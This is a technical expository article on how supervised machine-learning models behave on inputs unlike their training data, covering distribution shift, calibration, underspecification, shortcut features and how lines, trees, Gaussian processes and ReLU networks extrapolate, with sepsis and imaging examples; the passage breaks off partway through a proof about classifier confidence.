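# Out-of-distribution behaviour of supervised predictive models and definitions of their safety

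## Supervised prediction and inputs unlike the training data

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning that fits a function to labelled examples, such as X-rays with a radiologist's diagnosis or weather readings paired with the next day's temperature. The fitted function, called a supervised predictive model, then predicts labels for new cases. It returns an answer for any input in the right format, even one unlike anything in its training data. That answer may be grossly wrong, but it has the same form as the model's good answers. Engineers who put such models into hospitals, cars or power plants therefore need to know how the models behave on unfamiliar inputs, and what it would mean to call one safe. Researchers have defined safety in quite different ways.

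Hundreds of American hospitals, for example, run software that scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure that an infection can trigger. The input *x* here is the patient's age, pulse, blood counts and so on, and the label *y* is 1 if the patient later develops sepsis and 0 if not. The model is a function *f*, and *f*(*x*) is its prediction. A loss function *L* measures the error in a single case, often as the squared difference (*f*(*x*) − *y*)². If the model gives a patient a 30% risk and the patient then develops sepsis, the squared loss is 0.49.

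The quantity a developer would like to make small is the risk, the expected loss over the whole distribution *P* of patients and outcomes:

R(*f*) = E[*L*(*f*(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from *P*.

Nobody knows *P*, so nobody can compute this. What the developer has is *m* past patients, and training picks the *f* that makes the average loss on them small:

(1/*m*) · Σ *L*(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ).

The step from the second formula to the first needs an assumption, which Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, examine as a safety matter: the training examples are independent draws from the same distribution that future cases will come from. (They also insist that loss measures error, which is not yet harm.)

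### What a test score covers

A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so developers set some labelled cases aside and compute the average loss on those. If the set-aside cases come from *P* and nobody used them to tune the model, this average is an unbiased estimate of the risk under *P*. With thousands of cases, the estimate is usually fairly precise.

But risk is an average, so a model can be wrong about every member of a group that makes up one patient in a thousand and lose only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. It is also a long-run average. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that even a model with the lowest possible risk may incur losses far above that risk if it handles only a few cases.

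A model's measured performance also depends on what counts as a case. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, examined the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial score from the health-records company Epic Systems, on 31,951 hospital stays. They measured AUROC, which here is the probability that a random sepsis case gets a higher score than a random other case, so guessing at random would give 0.5. For the same model and patients, the AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before the onset of sepsis, and 0.62 when they counted every score the model issued.

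A test score measures a model's performance only on *P*, the distribution the test data came from. LiSep LSTM, a neural network that predicts septic shock, did well in internal validation but worse on intensive-care patients from Amsterdam. *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock* attributes the drop mainly to differences between the two patient populations.

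A predictive model can still rank patients well at new sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the same Epic model on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from its own validation sites. However, the same score meant different things at different sites, which AUROC does not measure. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have needed an alarm threshold of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia a threshold of 37. A Michigan hospital that used Emory's threshold would have missed more cases than it expected.

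### Rare, impossible, or from somewhere else

The phrase "unlike the training data" has several meanings. An input can be rare, like a 97-year-old with an unusual blood disorder at the hospital that supplied the training data. The training distribution has low density there but occasionally produces such patients. An input can also lie outside the distribution's support, the set of inputs it can produce. If the hospital admits only adults, an infant is outside the support. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also treats rare cases separately, because an outlier may come from a low-density region of the training distribution, and finding one does not show that the distribution has changed.

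It is hard to tell from data whether an unseen input is rare or impossible. If 10,000 patient records include no 97-year-old, such patients may never come, or one may come in every 50,000. Fitting a textbook distribution does not help, since a normal distribution fitted to human heights gives positive density to every height, even four metres, and so places nothing outside the support. In practice, we learn more about the support from knowing how the data arose, for instance that only adults were admitted, than from counting records.

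An out-of-distribution (OOD) input, in the usual sense, is one drawn from a distribution other than the training distribution, so the term describes where the input came from. A 50-year-old man with unremarkable readings who walks into the second hospital is OOD, although a hundred training patients may resemble him closely. If the link between readings and sepsis is the same in both hospitals, the model's prediction will be as good for him as for them. An OOD input is therefore not necessarily dangerous, and the 97-year-old may well be at greater risk of a bad prediction without being OOD.

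### Kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y factors as either P(X)·P(Y|X) or P(Y)·P(X|Y). *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) uses these factors to define four pure kinds of shift. Semantic shift, which Li and colleagues describe for classifiers, is a fifth kind.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | At the new hospital |
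|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | P(X), which inputs occur | P(Y\|X) | Patients are older, but the same readings carry the same risk |
| Concept | P(Y\|X), what the inputs imply | P(X) | A new treatment protocol changes the outcome for the same readings |
| Label | P(Y), how common each outcome is | P(X\|Y) | Sepsis is commoner but looks the same |
| Anti-causal | P(X\|Y), how an outcome shows itself | P(Y) | A different scanner renders the same illness differently |
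| Semantic | The set of classes | The model's list of possible answers | Patients arrive with a disease the model has no class for |

Real cases of distribution shift are hard to classify. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) gives an example of covariate shift from eICU, a database of American intensive-care admissions, in which one hospital has younger patients and another has older ones. The ages show that P(X) differs, but covariate shift also requires P(Y|X) to be the same at both hospitals, and only outcomes from the new hospital could show whether it is.

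Whether a shift is a covariate shift or a concept shift can depend on which variables the records include. Suppose that a genetic variant worsens the outlook and is more common among the second hospital's patients. If the records include the variant, this is covariate shift, because patients with the same readings and variant status have the same risk at both hospitals. If the records omit it, this is concept shift, because patients with the same readings have worse outcomes on average at the second hospital. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) lists such unrecorded factors among the causes of concept shift, along with differences in standards of care.

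Misidentifying the type of distribution shift can lead to the wrong remedy. Butler and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a sepsis model fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the inputs are distributed differently and apply importance weighting, the standard remedy for covariate shift, which counts some training cases more heavily so that the sample resembles the new patients. This hardly helps, because the hospitals use different monitors that give different numbers for the same patient. The measurements need to be recalibrated instead. Butler and colleagues add that pure shifts, in which only one part of the distribution changes, are the exception in healthcare.

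The Epic figures look like such a mixture. Sepsis rates at the four systems ranged from 2.2% to 7.1%, which suggests label shift. But the cut-off needed to catch 60% of septic patients also varied between hospitals, from 14 to 37. If only the sepsis rate differed, septic patients would have the same distribution of scores everywhere, and a single *f* would need the same cut-off in every hospital. Part of the variation may come from the model itself, since each site had tuned it on its own past patients before use. Wong and colleagues do not separate the effect of this tuning from that of distribution shift.

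Semantic shift is different because the correct label is not among those the model can predict. Butler and colleagues note that COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, and hospitals recorded early cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress. A classifier limited to those classes could not have labelled the cases correctly either. Researchers call such an input near OOD if it resembles the known classes, as COVID-19 resembles other pneumonias, and far OOD if it is plainly different, such as a holiday photograph given to a chest X-ray classifier, but there is no agreed distance that separates the two.

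### Unseen combinations and the convex hull

Checking that each value falls within the range of the training data does not catch every extrapolation. A person who is 190 cm tall and weighs 50 kg would pass, because plenty of adults are that height and plenty are that weight. But hardly anyone is both, so a prediction for such a person is an extrapolation. Statisticians call this hidden extrapolation.

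Linear regression comes with a tool for catching it. Put the *n* training inputs into a matrix *M*, one row each, with *p* columns including a column of ones for the intercept. The leverage of a new input *x*₀ is

h(*x*₀) = *x*₀ᵀ(*M*ᵀ*M*)⁻¹*x*₀.

The leverage of a point *x*₀ measures how far it lies from the centre of the training data, adjusted for each variable's spread and the correlations between variables. It is also proportional to the variance of the linear model's prediction at *x*₀ when the model is refitted to fresh labels. The average leverage of the training points is *p*/*n*. *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles* (Ash, Lancaster and Gotwalt, 2022) gives two customary warning thresholds, which are two or three times that average and the largest leverage in the training set.

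In an invented sample of 1,000 adults, the mean height is 170 cm (standard deviation 10), the mean weight is 70 kg (standard deviation 12) and the correlation between the two is 0.6. The average leverage is 0.003. Someone who is 190 cm tall and weighs 90 kg has a leverage of about 0.005. At the same height and a weight of 50 kg, the leverage is about 0.018, six times the average, although both weights are 20 kg from the mean.

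Software can select inputs unlike the training data on its own. Ash and colleagues fitted a linear model to data on diabetes patients and used an optimiser to find the inputs with the highest predicted disease progression. The result combined high LDL cholesterol with low total cholesterol, which is impossible because LDL is part of the total. This input had a leverage of 8.62, compared with a maximum of 0.18 in the training data.

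Leverage can miss gaps in the training data. If the training patients are all either very young or very old, a straight-line model has its lowest leverage at the ages in between, where there are no patients. Conn, Johnson and Boveng (2015), in *On Extrapolating Past the Range of Observed Data When Making Statistical Predictions*, show that leverage can reveal the gap once the model includes a squared term, so the result depends on the model as well as the data. They still found leverage useful. In one simulated wildlife survey that sampled mostly near a base camp, the estimate of total animal numbers was 57% too high over the whole area and 16% too high over the part that passed a generalised leverage test.

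A purely geometric definition of extrapolation would not depend on the model. The convex hull of the training points is the smallest convex region that contains them all. In two dimensions, it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. Many authors call a prediction interpolation if its input is inside the hull and extrapolation if its input is outside. This definition works tolerably well in two dimensions.

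*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) starts from a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the convex hull of *N* earlier points unless *N* exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/*d*. For *d* = 100, that is about 11 trillion points, although only the order of magnitude matters because the theorem holds in the limit. New points tend to fall outside the hull because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, where a point easily extends beyond the earlier ones in some direction.

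The same pattern appears in real data. The paper tested ImageNet, a collection with a million training photographs, using a trained image-recognition network that turns each picture into 512 numbers. When only 10 of those numbers were kept, 90% of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. That share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

Image classifiers label most ordinary test images correctly even though these images lie outside the convex hull of the training data, so being outside the hull cannot explain the classifiers' failures. Nor are correct predictions guaranteed for images inside it. For example, the pixel-by-pixel average of two training photographs is inside the hull by definition, but it looks like a double exposure, and the training set may contain no images like that.

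Some later work relaxes the requirement that inputs lie inside the training hull. *Over-parameterization* (2022) finds that test images fall outside the hull even with 64 features, but only to a limited extent, which suggests measuring how far outside an input lies. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) discusses an enlarged hull for the same reason. Someone must then choose the margin and the distance measure, since neither can be determined from geometry alone.

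### Confidence and calibration

Classifiers produce a number that looks as if it might do the job instead. For each class the model computes a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores *z*₁, …, *z*_K into positive numbers that add up to one:

probability of class *k* = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

Suppose a model scores pneumonia at 3, heart failure at 1 and a blood clot at 0. Softmax converts these scores into probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. The model predicts pneumonia with a confidence of 0.84. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to all three leaves the result unchanged. The probabilities always add up to one across the model's classes, so a classifier whose only classes are cat and dog must divide all its probability between them when the picture shows an aeroplane. Li and colleagues note that the split may be very uneven if the aeroplane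 has some feature that separates cats from dogs.

A confidence of 0.84 can be read as a probability only if the model is calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that, of 100 predictions a calibrated model makes with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. For example, suppose one bin holds 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.9, of which 45 are correct, and another holds 40 with an average confidence of 0.6, of which 24 are correct. The gaps are 0.15 and zero, so the expected calibration error is 0.09.

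Guo and colleagues found that the large image networks of their day were more accurate than older ones but overconfident. A simple fix, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one constant chosen on held-out data. This changes the confidence of each prediction but not the predicted class.

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. This would be true of a sepsis model that gave every patient at MetroHealth, the Cleveland system in the Epic study, a 2.2% probability of sepsis. The same model would be poorly calibrated at Oregon Health & Science University, where 7.1% of encounters involved sepsis, because its estimate would be too low by a factor of three. Calibration, like risk, is defined as an average over a distribution, and the repairs that Guo and colleagues tested rely on the held-out data and future cases having the same distribution. Accuracy and calibration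 tend to deteriorate together under distribution shift, as they did in a large earlier comparison cited in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021).

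## Why training data leave predictions elsewhere undetermined

More careful training on the same data cannot guarantee good predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The basic reason is logical and applies to every kind of supervised model. It takes four steps:

1. Training checks a function only at inputs for which there are labelled examples.
2. Many functions fit those examples about equally well and differ on other inputs.
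3. The inductive bias, meaning the assumptions built into the model class and its training, picks one of these functions.
4. Nothing in the training data ensures that the pick is right for other inputs.

For a single numerical input, step 2 takes one line to prove. If *f* fits the training points *x*₁, …, *x*ₘ exactly, then so does

*f*(*x*) + *c*·(*x* − *x*₁)(*x* − *x*₂)…(*x* − *x*ₘ)

for any number *c*, because the added term is zero at every training point. At any other input, a suitable *c* gives any value at all.

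Most of these functions vary sharply between the training points, and a test on held-out cases would reveal their errors. But such a test covers only the training distribution. If a hospital admits only adults, two models that agree about every adult but disagree about infants have identical risk there, so we cannot determine which model is right about infants from its patients' data, however many patients it has.

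Training a model requires an inductive bias, and a correct one is very useful. A straight line fitted to a spring's length under loads of one to five kilograms will predict the length at six kilograms well, because springs stretch almost linearly. At sixty kilograms the spring may have bent out of shape, and nobody can tell from the five measurements at what load that happens. The training data therefore cannot establish that predictions elsewhere are right, but this does not imply that they are usually wrong. How often they are wrong is an empirical question.

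### One growth rate, many epidemics

The main evidence comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), which calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with about the same risk on the training distribution. The paper's simplest example is an epidemic.

The standard SIR model divides a population of *N* people into susceptible (*S*), infected (*I*) and recovered. Infected people transmit the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for *D* days on average, so the number of infected people changes at the rate

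d*I*/d*t* = β·(*S*/*N*)·*I* − *I*/*D*.

Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so *S*/*N* is close to 1 and the right-hand side becomes (β − 1/*D*)·*I*. Infections grow exponentially at rate β − 1/*D*, so early case counts determine only that difference.

Suppose the counts show a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so infections double every three and a half days. A disease with β = 1.2 and *D* = 1 fits these counts, and so does one with β = 0.25 and *D* = 20. The share of people infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln(β*D*))/(β*D*), which is 1.5% for the one-day infection and 48% for the 20-day one. In a city of a million, about 15,000 people would be infected at the peak in the first case and about 478,000 in the second.

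D'Amour and colleagues simulated such an epidemic and fitted β and *D* to its early phase. The fitted values depended on the value of *D* at which the fitting algorithm started, and forecasts that matched the early data equally well predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. This happened even though the fitted equations were the ones that generated the data, which real forecasters can never count on. Epidemiologists address the problem by using information from other sources, such as how long patients carry the virus and how often people meet.

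### Equal test scores, unequal models

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same thing in large neural networks. They trained a model many times, changing only details that nobody would expect to matter, usually the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. They confirmed that the copies scored nearly equally on ordinary test data, then ran stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs chosen to show whether a model behaves as its users need.

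Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

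With medical images, the variation also affected calibration. Ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease differed only in their random starting point for the last stage of training. Two that were compared closely had nearly identical calibration curves for each of the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different curves for a fifth type that was not in the data. A hospital using the fifth type would therefore get differently calibrated risk estimates depending on which network it received.

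For language, the group trained BERT, a text model that Google released in 2018, from scratch five times and adapted each version to a task twenty times. On one task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, all hundred models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The stress test used sentences whose wording settles the answer, but a model can also guess from stereotypes about who does which job. The correlation between the models' gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found a similarly wide range, 0.31 to 0.55, across entirely different types of model.

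In the example from medical records, networks predict acute kidney injury. The timing of a blood test partly reflects hospital routine, so the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests unrelated to the diagnosis. The gap between the best and worst of fifteen networks on the main performance measure was 1.1 to 1.2 points before these changes, depending on the time of day, and 1.6 to 2.0 points afterwards. The gap widened modestly, but individual decisions changed a lot. When the researchers shifted early-morning records to the evening, one network dropped 1,700 of its warnings and another, which differed only in its random seed, dropped 1,663, but only 646 of the dropped warnings were the same.

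Underspecification occurs in linear models too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genes. Neighbouring genetic variants tend to occur together, so each model could use a different variant from the same cluster with almost no effect on its accuracy among British people. The models' accuracy varied far more among other people, and the rank correlation between accuracy in the two groups was only 0.135.

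On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, the fifty ResNet copies averaged 25.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Accuracy fell from 75.9% by nearly the same amount for every copy, so random seeds explain almost none of the fall. But the copies disagreed with each other on about half of the pictures, so they made different mistakes at similar rates. D'Amour and colleagues think their method underestimates the variation among models that fit equally well, because changing the seed explores only a small part of the range of such models. Changing the seed also cannot reveal a mistake that every seed leads to.

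*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds the variation between random seeds to the usual statistical uncertainty in medical imaging. Anyone comparing two products then needs more evidence to claim that one model beats the other.

### Shortcut features

Some mistakes do recur in every copy. A shortcut feature is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails outside it. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. The marks reflect the doctor's opinion, which helps predict the label, so the most accurate model on the training distribution has to use them. They call this a structural failure because dropping the cue lowers test accuracy, whereas with underspecification some equally accurate model does not use the bad cue.

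Removing a column from the training data does not necessarily remove the cue it contains. One of the kidney models was a network trained without the time of day, and it did as well on ordinary test data as the networks that had it. However, the time could still be predicted with 85% accuracy from what that network had learnt, because other entries in the records vary with the hour.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. A network trained on the Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

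The pneumonia network scored 0.931 on the pooled test largely because it could tell the hospitals apart. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave 0.861. Another network identified the source of over 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images, partly from the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the picture, though most other regions of the image also revealed the hospital. The pneumonia network scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. Its score in Indiana was no lower than either of these, so the pooled score had overstated how well it detected pneumonia.

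Zech and colleagues then deliberately varied the strength of the cue. They assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% overall had pneumonia.

| Pneumonia rate in training data | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

So the better the model did in the ordinary test, the worse it did elsewhere. The right-hand column is imprecise because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. But the rise from 0.739 to 0.899 is based on much more data, and it is what one would expect if the network used the hospital as a cue.

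Even if the hospital can be identified from an image, the diagnosis may not depend on the hospital. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) stresses this distinction and recommends changing the suspected cue while keeping the medical content fixed, to see whether the prediction changes. The experiment with pneumonia rates is convincing because it comes close to this test by breaking the link between hospital and disease.

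### Larger models and broader data

Many of the models above are small by current standards and were trained on narrow data. One could object that larger models and broader data reduce the problem. Few inputs would be truly new to a model trained on nearly everything, and a marker found at only one hospital would be of little use for prediction when the data come from a thousand hospitals.

D'Amour and colleagues themselves report some evidence for this. Big Transfer, a larger image model first trained on about 300 million pictures, scored 52.0% on ObjectNet, twice ResNet-50's score. Yet pairs of Big Transfer models that differed only in their last stage of training disagreed on 25% of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with 9% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

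Researchers have recently tested the objection hardest on pathology foundation models. These networks learn from large archives of tissue images, usually without labels, and other developers then adapt them to particular diagnoses. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) introduced a robustness index, which measures whether the images a model represents as similar share a cancer type or a hospital. All ten models tested represented the hospital strongly, and cancer type outweighed it in only one.

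Size does help here. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports a study by Kömen and colleagues of 20 such models, in which robustness correlated with the amount of training data (0.692), although no model was fully robust. *HERO* (2026) finds that the index rises steadily with the logarithm of archive size among six public models, but adds that the number of slides alone does not guarantee robustness. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) found that twelve foundation models withstood realistic image changes better than older networks. But medium-sized models did about as well as the largest, and accuracy still fell when the test images were deliberately unlike the training images.

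The breadth of training data may matter more than its size. Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity*, showed models a tissue image and asked whether it was more similar to an image of the same tissue from a different slide or hospital, or to one of different tissue from the same source. General-purpose models that handle text and images beat the pathology specialists, and more pathology data did not close the gap. I would not rely heavily on this result, because in one breast-cancer set the general models were right 53% to 57% of the time and the specialists 44% to 46%, when guessing would give 50%. In another, every model did worse than guessing. The general models also had written instructions to ignore differences in staining, and the specialists could not receive such instructions.

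Broad training has not removed shortcuts from general models either. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested whether 15 models that answer questions about images would rely on 124 misleading patterns, and even the best often did. Models released since mid-2025 may do better.

The most direct test of data volume is *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko, 2026). The researchers took eight real prediction tasks, including flight delays, bank fraud and weather, and increased the training data from 10,000 rows to as many as ten million while keeping the test sets fixed. More data usually improved predictions for both the training period and later periods. But from about a million rows, extra data could improve predictions for the training period while making those for later periods worse. This happened on several tasks when the researchers chose settings and stopping points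 by performance on held-out data from the training period. When they chose by performance on data from a later period, neural networks generally held steady or improved as the training set grew.

That result fits the four-step argument, because a few cases from the setting where predictions are needed can rule out models that millions of cases from elsewhere cannot. Most of this evidence suggests that scale reduces the problem, but unevenly, and a larger model can do worse. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that increasing the size of one type of classifier helped on shifted satellite images and online comments, but on tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital, a model beat one 5.5 times its size.

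### What more data can and cannot fix

More data help when they cover inputs absent from the original training data or break a link between a cue and the label. Case counts from later in an epidemic show whether the infection is short or long. Pictures from the fifth camera would show which eye-disease networks perform poorly on its images. In the pneumonia study, when disease rates at the two hospitals were equal, the hospital was no longer a useful cue, and the gap between internal and external scores disappeared.

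Developers can also train a model to rely less on a cue once someone has identified it. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) did this for differences in staining and scanners, and the robustness index of every pathology model tested rose by between 0.048 and 0.366. The models kept most of their ability to tell tissue types apart.

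Collecting data from more places does not stop a model from relying on a cue that is correlated with the label in all of them. Zech and colleagues mention chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Many X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung therefore also show a tube, and a network may learn to detect the tube because it is easier to see than the collapse. Adding more hospitals would not help, because they use chest tubes too, and the network would pass external tests at each of them. But it would miss emergency patients who have a collapsed lung and no tube yet. To correct this, developers need either X-rays taken before treatment, or a doctor who knows that the tube is not the disease and a model that lets her see and remove the tube's influence.

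## What common models output far from their training data

A model's inductive bias determines any prediction that the training data leave open. For the most common model classes, we can work out fairly precisely what that prediction will be. Suppose the labels follow *y* = *x* for inputs from 0 to 10, and we want a prediction at 30.

### Lines, trees and Gaussian processes

A linear model fits the line *y* = *x* and continues it at the same slope however far the input is from the training data, so it predicts 30 for an input of 30.

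A decision tree splits the inputs into groups, called leaves, at thresholds such as 9.5. For each leaf, it predicts the average label of the training examples in that leaf. *Local Gaussian process extrapolation for BART models with applications to causal inference* (2022) notes that leaves at the edge of the data can extend to infinity. The tree therefore predicts about 10 for an input of 30, the same as for an input of 10.

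A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a random resample of the data. Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu (2019), in *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests*, write its prediction as a weighted average of the training labels:

*f*(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ(*x*)·*y*ᵢ, with every *w*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ 0 and Σ *w*ᵢ(*x*) = 1.

A random forest cannot predict a value higher than the highest training label or lower than the lowest. This limits its use in forecasting Iowa's corn harvest, because better seed and farming methods have raised yields and a forest cannot forecast a record. For 2015, its root mean square error was slightly more than 10% higher than that of linear regression. The paper's remedy is to fit a linear model first and train the forest on its residuals. Far from the training data, the forest's part of the prediction is constant and the linear part keeps its slope. In simulations, this worked much better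 than a forest alone, but the true relationship was linear in the variable that went out of range.

*Beyond the exoplanet mass-radius relation* (2019) used a random forest to predict the radius of the planet GJ 357 b from properties of the planet and its star. The prediction was the same for every stellar mass above 1.6 times the Sun's, including masses beyond the training range. Trees can still help forecast values outside the training range if they do not produce the forecast directly. *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) uses them to set the parameters of a forecasting formula, which can return values higher than any in the training data.

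A Gaussian process treats the unknown function as random. Before seeing any data, its user chooses a prior mean *m*(*x*) and a kernel *k*, which gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. After training, the prediction is

*f*(*x*) = *m*(*x*) + Σ *w*ᵢ·*k*(*x*, *x*ᵢ),

with weights *w*ᵢ computed from the training data. The usual squared-exponential kernel is proportional to exp(−(*x* − *x*ᵢ)²/(2ℓ²)), where ℓ is a length scale. If ℓ is 3, the kernel between 30 and the nearest training input, 10, is about two ten-billionths of its maximum. The sum is then practically zero, and the prediction is the prior mean. Many users set this mean to zero, in which case the model predicts 0.

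*Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021) fitted a Gaussian process to 15 points between −1 and 1 from a simulated function, a rising line with a wave added. Further out, the model's predictions returned to zero, and the paper concludes that robust extrapolation would need a non-zero mean or a kernel with a longer reach. *Nuclear-physics-guided Gaussian Processes* (2026) tested two choices of mean. Outside the training region, predictions deviated significantly from the data with a constant mean but followed the data reasonably well with a mean based on nuclear physics.

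Unlike a line or a tree, a Gaussian process also gives a standard deviation, which grows towards its prior value as the input moves away from the data. This is a useful warning, but the prior value is also an assumption. If the prior standard deviation is 10, the 95% interval at an input of 30 runs from about −20 to 20, which would include a true value of 10 but not 30.

### Neural networks

Neural networks alternate linear maps with a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Each ReLU unit is therefore either off or on for a given input. As long as no unit switches, the network computes a single affine function (a linear function plus a constant). There are finitely many on-off patterns, so the input space splits into finitely many flat-sided regions, with one affine function in each.

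Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that every ray from the origin eventually enters a region where the network is affine and stays there. There are finitely many regions, and each is convex, so a ray that leaves one cannot return to it. Once the ray is in its final region, the network's output changes at a constant rate along it.

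The point beyond which a network's predictions follow a straight line could in principle be very far from the training data, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that it is usually close. They fitted straight lines to the predictions of many networks outside the training range, and the lines always explained more than 99% of the variation. They also proved that, for very wide two-layer networks, the slope comes within ε of its final value at a distance of order 1/ε.

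ReLU networks therefore extrapolate badly when the true function is curved. Xu and colleagues found that they failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. The networks extrapolated linear functions well if the training inputs covered every direction from the origin, but not if, for example, one input variable was always positive or never changed. In our example, a well-trained ReLU network will predict roughly 30 for an input of 30. We have no reason to expect a good prediction for −30, because none of the training inputs are negative.

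Many newer networks contain layer normalisation, an operation that subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so making all the values a thousand times larger does not change the result. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, study infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, and average the output over random starting weights. With at least one layer normalisation, this average stays within a finite bound for every input, whatever the training set. Without it, the average grows without limit for some training sets. They also show that some weights fit the training data perfectly and still give unbounded outputs despite the normalisation, so the guarantee depends on the training process as well as the architecture.

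As the theory predicts, small networks without normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those with it soon levelled off. In a more realistic test, Ziomek and colleagues trained models to predict a structural property of proteins, using only proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, then tested them on larger ones. Normalised networks explained 50% of the variation among the large proteins, compared with 31% for a plain network and 27% for XGBoost, a popular method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. On small proteins, all the models explained between 58% and 61%.

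### One set of data, two possible truths

Levelling off helped with the proteins, but it is not always right. Identical labels between 0 and 10 can come from relationships that differ beyond that range. If *x* is hours worked and *y* is pay, the true value of *y* at *x* = 30 is 30, but if *x* is fertiliser and *y* is the extra crop it yields, the true value may well level off at 10.

| Model | Prediction at 30 | Error if the truth is 30 | Error if the truth is 10 |
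|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| ReLU network | about 30 | about 0 | about 20 |
| Tree or forest | about 10 | about 20 | about 0 |
| Gaussian process with zero mean | about 0 | about 30 | about 10 |
| Model that falls back on the average label | 5 | 25 | 5 |

No extrapolation rule is right in both cases. A method that uses only the data must make the same prediction in each, and the two true values are 20 apart, so its error is at least 10 in one of them. Predicting 20 would limit the error to 10 in both cases but would never be right. Doing better requires knowing something about pay or crops. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own result, since a bounded prediction is wrong if the true value keeps rising.

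### Confidence that approaches certainty

Far from the training data, a large error in a numerical prediction may look odd, but a classifier's outputs always look like probabilities, and a ReLU network can assign one class a probability close to 1.

The theorem of Hein and colleagues concerns a ReLU classifier whose logits are affine in each region. Write them as *Vx* + *a*, where the matrix *V* has one row *v*ₖ for each class. Suppose that no region's *V* contains two identical rows. Then for almost every input *x* there is a class *k* such that

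probability of class *k* at α*x* → 1 as α → ∞.

In other words, if we multiply the input by a large enough number, the network becomes as confident as we like. The proof takes three steps:

1. For large α, the input α*x* stays in one region, so the logit of each class is a straight line in α with slope *v*ₖ·*x*.
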